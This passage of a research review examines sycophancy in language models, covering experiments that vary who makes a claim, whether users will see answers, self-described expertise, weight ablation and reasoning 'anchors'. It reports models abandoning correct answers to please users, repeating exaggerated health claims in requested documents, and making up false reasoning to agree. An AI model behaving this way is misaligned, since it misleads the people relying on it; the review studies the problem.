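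The constant a is the model's expressed credence when the user is neutral. The score is the slope b, averaged over all propositions and multiplied by 100.

Suppose a model has a slope of 0.2 and expresses a credence of 0.20 to a user whose own credence is 0.5. A user at 0.9 has log-odds that are 2.2 higher. The model's log-odds rise by a fifth of that, 0.44, so it expresses a credence of about 0.28 to this user. With a slope of 0.7, it would express a credence of 0.54, agreeing with the user that the claim is more likely true than not.

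The researchers used 349 propositions on subjects from nutrition and history to moral and paranormal claims. Two language models wrote about 32 prompts for each proposition, 11,172 in all, and 18 models answered them. Hardly any of this text states a probability, so the same two language models also acted as judges, estimating how much someone who sincerely wrote each text would pay for a ticket worth a dollar if the proposition was true. The researchers discarded texts on which the judges differed by more than 0.2, and prompts in which either judge found substantive new evidence. When people rated a sample of the answers, their median estimates correlated with the judges' at 0.77.

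Some prompts were conversational. Others told the model to produce something, such as a report, and could take the proposition for granted. The researchers kept only prompts for which an accurate view mattered. A doctor's request for a report that recommends discharge because "the symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk" would count, but a request for debating points in favour of school uniforms would not. Six of the flagship models of August 2026 scored as follows:

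| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models scored higher on instructions than in conversation. The choice of judge hardly affected the ranking, but it did affect the scores. On instructions, one judge's scores were 6 to 34 points higher than the other's.

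On public questions like these, a stranger's unsupported opinion adds little to what a model learned in training, so a model that weighed it sensibly should score close to zero. The researchers acknowledge that a model that never changed its answers would too. Fable 5's score of 1 in conversation is therefore compatible with either good judgement or stubbornness.

The gap between the two columns is hard to explain as the models revising their views. It is unclear why a user's assumption would change a model's view more when the user wants a document than when the user wants an answer. The models seem instead to accept the premise for the task, as a lawyer accepts her client's story. A model can also do the task without accepting the premise. When one prompt asked for signage that overstated a health claim, Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggerated figure, while Fable 5 corrected it in the sign. The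 score measures only expressed support, so it does not show whether Grok 4.6 believed the figure.

### Varying who makes the claim

If models adopt a user's claim in order to please the user, the same claim should have much less effect when it comes from somebody else. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence supporting the wrong option that was most tempting to another model. They kept the question and wrong option fixed and varied the source, which could be the user, a friend or stranger whom the user had asked, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources in agreement, or a lookup tool that the model called.

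Every kind of source swayed the models, but credible sources did so far more often than the user, and the user more often than the friend or stranger. Pure copying doesn't predict this order, because the wrong option appears in the context each time. Accommodation predicts that the user will have the most influence, but only the user's lead over the friend fits that prediction.

The researchers then described an independent source as correct 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time. The models followed it more often as the figure rose. Following a reliable source to a wrong answer can even be the best response. Suppose that a question has ten options, and that a model has a credence of 0.9 in option A, 0.05 in B and 0.05 in the rest together. A source says B. If the source's mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong options, Bayes' rule gives these credences in B:

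- 0.11 if the source is right 20 per cent of the time;
- 0.32 if it is right 50 per cent of the time;
- 0.81 if it is right 90 per cent of the time.

So the model should keep A in the first two cases and switch to B in the third, even if A is correct. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge a change of answer by the support available at the time rather than by whether the new answer is right.

In another version, the user and an outside source backed different wrong options in the same prompt, for instance "A university professor says the answer is C. I believe the answer is D." The researchers also swapped the options so that neither side benefited from having the more plausible one. When the models changed their answers, they sided with the more trustworthy-sounding source over the user, often by a large margin, which they would not have done if they were only trying to please the user.

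These results show that the models respond to descriptions of reliability, but not that they assess reliability themselves. In human writing, a statement like "a peer-reviewed reference gives the answer as C" is usually followed by agreement that the answer is C. A model could have learned this pattern without treating anyone as likely to be right. A harder test would leave out the description and show the model a source's earlier answers to questions that the model can check for itself. If the model then trusted a source with nine right answers out of ten more than a source with two, it would have worked out their reliability from their answers.

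### Whether the models play to an audience

A model might also accommodate the user when the claim comes from a textbook, if it predicts that the user will agree with textbooks. Shapira and colleagues therefore varied what they told the model about who would see its answer. In one condition, the user would see it and might respond. In the other, only an independent grader would see it, and the user could never find it out. In both, they told the model that its score depended only on being correct.

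The user's wrong opinion shifted the answers by about the same amount whether the user or only a grader would receive the response. This would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions about the audience, so the researchers asked them who would receive the response. They also added a small game next to the factual question, in which the models chose between two moves, RELAY and SAFE. In one version, RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE earned 0.4 points either way. A model that kept track of its audience should therefore choose RELAY when the user would receive the response and SAFE when only the grader would. The models understood the conditions and used them when they mattered to the task.

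This is good evidence against accommodation as a strategy, in which a model infers what the user wants to hear and answers accordingly. But accommodation could also be a habit. If raters rewarded agreement throughout a model's training, the model may agree whether or not there is anyone to please. No test that changes only the audience, including the one with the private grader, can rule this out.

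### Users who say they are experts

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the finding that models respond to reliability. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models, each with roughly 7 billion weights, exam questions together with a user's wrong opinion. The models agreed with the user 64 per cent of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the opinion itself causes the agreement and that the user's authority plays no part.

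A difference in ability between small models from 2024 and earlier and leading models from 2026 can be at most part of the explanation. Shapira and colleagues also tested two of Wang and colleagues' seven models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Both moved further toward an answer suggested by an outside source with a good record than toward one suggested by a user who simply stated an opinion. When the claim was wrong, Llama's log-odds for the suggested answer rose by 5.6 for the user and 6.5 for the reliable source, and Qwen's rose by 16.4 and 25.0.

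A better explanation is that the experiments varied different things. Wang and colleagues changed what users claimed about themselves, whereas Shapira and colleagues compared users with outside sources and often stated how accurate those sources were. Anyone can type "I am a professor", so a careful reader might discount it. Models do seem to accept users' claims about other things. When a user reported that a lookup tool had returned an answer, most of the leading models followed it nearly as often as when they received the tool's output directly.

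Even so, the results conflict on whether an outside professor influences a model more than the user does. Wang and colleagues also put the expert's opinion in the third person ("A professor of computer science... and they believe"), and this swayed all seven models less than the same opinion from a user who claimed to be the expert, by an average of 13.6 per cent. In Shapira and colleagues' study, the outside professor had more influence than the user. The wording may account for this, since their professor "is known for reliable judgments". To settle it, an experimenter would have to give the user and the outsider the same stated record, such as nine correct answers out of ten, and compare their influence on the same questions.

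Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the models do not represent the user's expertise at all. In Llama's last layer, activations overlapped for prompts in which the user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert, while activations for prompts with only an opinion were separate. But the plot showing this overlap keeps only the largest differences between activations. Prompts with a self-description differ in many ways from those without one, and this contrast could hide a smaller difference between levels of expertise. A probe trained to tell beginners from experts would be a fairer test.

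### Separating the user's influence from the opinion's

*BASIL* describes another way to measure how much of a shift is due to the user in particular. The researchers asked models for probabilities on uncertain matters, such as how a conversation would end or whether an action was moral. They asked each question with no opinion, with an opinion from a third person who had a common first name, and with the same opinion from the user.

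In GPT-4o mini, a third person's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.32 on average, and the same opinion from the user raised them by 0.40. A probability of 0.50 would rise to 0.58 with the third person and 0.60 with the user. In Llama 3.2 3B, a third person's opinion slightly lowered the log-odds, by 0.08, but they were 0.62 higher when the same opinion came from the user. A probability of 0.50 would fall to 0.48 with the third person but rise to 0.63 with the user. So most of GPT-4o mini's shift could be a response to evidence, while Llama's looks like accommodation of the user, unless Llama has some reason to think that users know more than other people.

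The researchers also checked whether the final probability was the right size by applying Bayes' rule to probabilities that the model itself had stated. Suppose a model gives an outcome a probability of 0.5, and gives a piece of evidence a probability of 0.6 if the outcome happens and 0.3 if it does not. After seeing the evidence, it should give the outcome a probability of 0.67. A user who expects the outcome will push the model's answer up, which increases the error if the model had overshot to 0.75 and reduces it if the model had stopped short at 0.60. The errors changed this way in most of the models tested. A sycophantic model can therefore look more rational because it would otherwise have been too cautious.

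This standard has a drawback for studying deference, because its formula includes the evidence but gives the opinion no weight. A model that sensibly moved from 0.67 to 0.70 because a well-informed user agreed would be marked wrong. The comparison with a third person is fairer because it allows for whatever information an opinion carries.

### Judging a speaker and judging a statement

Models also change their verdicts when there is no user with an opinion to please. Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026), in *DialDefer*, had four models judge the same content in two forms. In one, the model read a statement and answered "Is this statement correct?" In the other, it read a short dialogue in which Speaker 1 asked a question and Speaker 2 gave the answer, and it then had to say whether Speaker 2 was correct. Their score is

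(accuracy on correct speakers − accuracy on true statements) − (accuracy on incorrect speakers − accuracy on false statements)

Suppose that a model correctly judges 60 per cent of true statements and 80 per cent of false ones, but 75 per cent of correct speakers and 65 per cent of incorrect ones. Its average accuracy is 70 per cent for both statements and speakers, but it judges speakers correct much more often than it judges statements true. Switching from statements to speakers raises its accuracy on true claims by 15 points and lowers its accuracy on false ones by 15, so its score is 15 − (−15) = 30. A negative score means that a model judges speakers correct less often than it judges statements true.

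Overall, Qwen2.5 7B scored 34 and Gemma 3 12B scored 30. GPT-4o averaged −1, but it scored −53 on graduate-level science and 58 on real arguments between people on the forum Reddit. The highest score was Gemma's 87 on the Reddit arguments. Whether the speakers were people or AI systems also made a difference of up to 17.7 points. Rabbani and colleagues suggest that models treat disagreeing with a person as worse than disagreeing with a machine.

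Copying does not explain these shifts, since both forms contain the same claim. But the shifts may have little to do with changes of view, because "Is Speaker 2 correct?" can also mean "Did Speaker 2 say something reasonable?" In one example, somebody asks how to help a friend whose private details are being spread online, and the reply is to block and ignore the culprit. GPT-4o mini rejected the claim that this was the correct answer, but when Speaker 2 gave the same advice, the model called it a reasonable way to avoid escalation. Both verdicts could express a single view of the advice. In 27 per cent of the changed verdicts that the researchers analysed, the model's reasoning had shifted from assessing facts to validating feelings.

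### Yielding less often means learning less often

A model that rarely adopts users' claims may be good at telling strong claims from weak ones, or it may just rarely change its answers. Shapira and colleagues compared how often each model adopted a suggestion from the user and from a source they described as trustworthy. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so the model should have adopted it.

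Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of the user's suggestions and 27 per cent of the trustworthy source's, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 would score much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also rejected most of the good advice. Sonnet 5 distinguished more clearly between the two sources, though it adopted suggestions from both too readily. When the researchers instructed the models to be less sycophantic, instructions that made a model adopt fewer of the user's suggestions also made it adopt fewer of the trustworthy source's, and the two reductions were closely correlated.

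To find out whether the two tendencies share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues removed some of the weights that support sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B:

1. They collected 512 examples for each model in which it had given up a correct answer under pressure from a user.
2. For every weight w in the main parts of the network, they calculated −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, where ℓ is a number that rises as the sycophantic answer becomes less likely. This estimates how far setting the weight to zero would push ℓ up. For a weight of 0.02 and a derivative of −5, the result is 0.1, which means that the sycophantic answer would become about 10 per cent less likely.
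3. They set aside weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions.
4. They set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among the rest to zero, about one in every ten million.

On new questions, Llama abandoned 38 per cent of its correct answers in deference to a user, down from 57 per cent, and Qwen abandoned 29 per cent, down from 51. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The models' other abilities remained largely intact, including the ability to learn made-up labels from examples in the context.

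None of the examples in step 1 involved an outside source, but the models also became less responsive to those. The table gives the average rise in the log-odds of the suggested answer:

| | User, before | User, after | Reliable source, before | Reliable source, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, wrong suggestion | 5.6 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| Llama, correct suggestion | 5.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Qwen, wrong suggestion | 16.4 | 9.4 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
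| Qwen, correct suggestion | 19.1 | 13.3 | 24.9 | 18.7 |

The researchers then repeated the selection using only examples with reliable outside sources, and about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. By comparison, 70 to 85 per cent were the same when they repeated the original selection with fresh examples of sycophancy, and only about 1 per cent were the same when they selected weights that support the recall of facts.

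Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy about facts is a fault in the general process by which models revise their answers in response to context. Their experiment makes it unlikely that these two models have a separate mechanism for pleasing users about facts. But a mechanism that copies suggested answers could also use the same weights for answers suggested by users and by textbooks, so the shared weights do not show that the models are weighing evidence.

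In some of the study's prompts, the user expressed a wish instead of a belief, such as "I really want the answer to be B". A wish is not evidence about a school science question, yet Llama changed 58 per cent of its correct answers in response to wishes, about the same as for beliefs. Qwen changed 74 per cent, many more than for beliefs. Removing the 1,000 weights reduced yielding to wishes as well as beliefs. In these small models, the weights that help a professor's claim change the answer also help a wish change it, which fits copying or accommodation better than revision.

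When Llama was instructed to consider whether the user's claims were correct before agreeing, it treated wishes and beliefs differently, yielding to 4 per cent of wishes and 22 per cent of stated beliefs. But it still yielded 79 per cent of the time when the user gave something in the form of an argument, even one as empty as "the wording rules out the other choices".

### What goes on inside a model as it gives way

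On the simplest account of accommodation, a model that accommodates a user works out the correct answer and then overrides it. Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B with the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. When the prompt contained no opinion, the model came to favour the correct answer in the second half of the network. When the prompt contained a wrong opinion, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer, and from about layer 19 of 32 it favoured the user's. This counts against the simplest account. But the logit lens detects only the answer the model is about to give, so the model might still represent the truth in a form the method misses.

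Wang and colleagues also replaced the activations at Llama's last layer with those from a prompt without the opinion, and the model agreed with the user much less often. They present this as proof that late-layer activations cause sycophancy. But replacing the last layer's activations comes close to replacing the answer itself, so we learn little from the result about how the model arrived at its answer.

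Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found a more specific cause in two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. After the model answered correctly, the user replied with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Probes could predict whether the model would give in from a few attention heads, the separate units that make up attention in each layer, in the middle layers. Shifting those heads' activations away from the sycophantic direction reduced the rate of giving in from 41 to 34 per cent in one model and from 52 to 25 per cent in the other.

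These heads attended heavily to the words in which the user expressed doubt. The direction that controlled yielding overlapped little with directions that earlier researchers had linked to truthful answers, and Genadi and colleagues infer that factual accuracy and resistance to pressure depend on related but distinct mechanisms. We would expect more overlap if yielding were simply a change in what the model represents as true, so their result favours accommodation to some extent. However, a model that weighed the user's doubt as evidence would also have to attend to those words.

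When a model reasons in writing, researchers may be able to see when it starts to agree with the user. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four such models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. In each conversation, a user shared a personal worry or uncertainty over several turns, then asked a science question and suggested a wrong answer. When a model agreed, Duszenko had it continue its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if the share of correct final answers was at least 50 percentage points lower with the sentence than without it.

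In one conversation, a user whose grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami suggested that tidal waves and sedimentation are what happens where tectonic plates meet. The correct option was earthquakes and volcanoes. For its first four sentences, the model favoured the correct option by odds of about 220 to 1. In the fifth, it mentioned the destroyed village and wrote that it was leaning towards tidal waves. The odds were then about 11 to 1 in favour of the user's answer.

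Across the four models, probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt predicted whether an anchor lay ahead with 55 to 68 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. At the anchor itself, their accuracy was 73 to 78 per cent. Agreement therefore seems to build up as the model reasons, and the model usually has not settled on it when it finishes reading the user's message. In Llama, the anchors tended to come early, between 5 and 15 per cent of the way through.

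We would expect gradual agreement if a model were persuading itself, but the content of the anchors does not suggest a sober assessment of evidence. In 41 per cent of its anchors, the Llama model made up plausible but false reasoning. In another 22 per cent, it treated the user's suggestion as a constraint on the answer rather than a hypothesis. A lost village is a reason to be kind to the user, but it has no bearing on geology. Duszenko designed the conversations to create emotional pressure, so they may show more about how models accommodate people than about how they respond to opinions in general.

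### The evidence for each condition of deference

The five conditions of epistemic deference fare differently in these experiments:

1. *The system has a stance.* Most of the experiments begin with a question that the model answers correctly on its own, but an answer is weaker evidence of a stance than the bets and decisions that reveal credences.
2. *It registers what the source holds or says.* Models respond differently to "I believe" and "they believe", and to a professor and a friend. But Llama and Qwen gave way to a wish at least as often as to a belief, so they may register little more than which answer the user mentioned with approval.
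3. *It treats the source as more or less reliable.* The leading models do this in a graded way when the prompt states how reliable an outside source is. Smaller models do it less well, and hardly at all when users describe their own expertise.
4. *Its stance changes because of the source.* The experimenters chose the suggested answers themselves and often reversed them, so it is clear that the claim causes the change of answer. Whether a stance changes along with the answer is less clear.
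5. *The change shows in what it goes on to infer and do.* Hardly any of these experiments test this, because most of them end when the model has chosen a letter or stated a probability.

Of the three explanations, revision best fits the leading models on factual questions. Copying doesn't explain why a source's stated accuracy affects them, and strategic accommodation doesn't explain why some models side with a professor against the user or yield just as much when the user will never know. Small models are swayed by wishes and emotional appeals, which suggests copying and accommodation. Many models of all sizes seem to accept premises in a user's instruction that they would dispute in conversation.

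Even for the leading models, the case that they revise their beliefs depends on the fifth condition. A model might have learned which sources' answers to repeat without believing them, and it would choose the same letters as a model that had revised its beliefs. The two would differ only in later tasks that depended on the answer.
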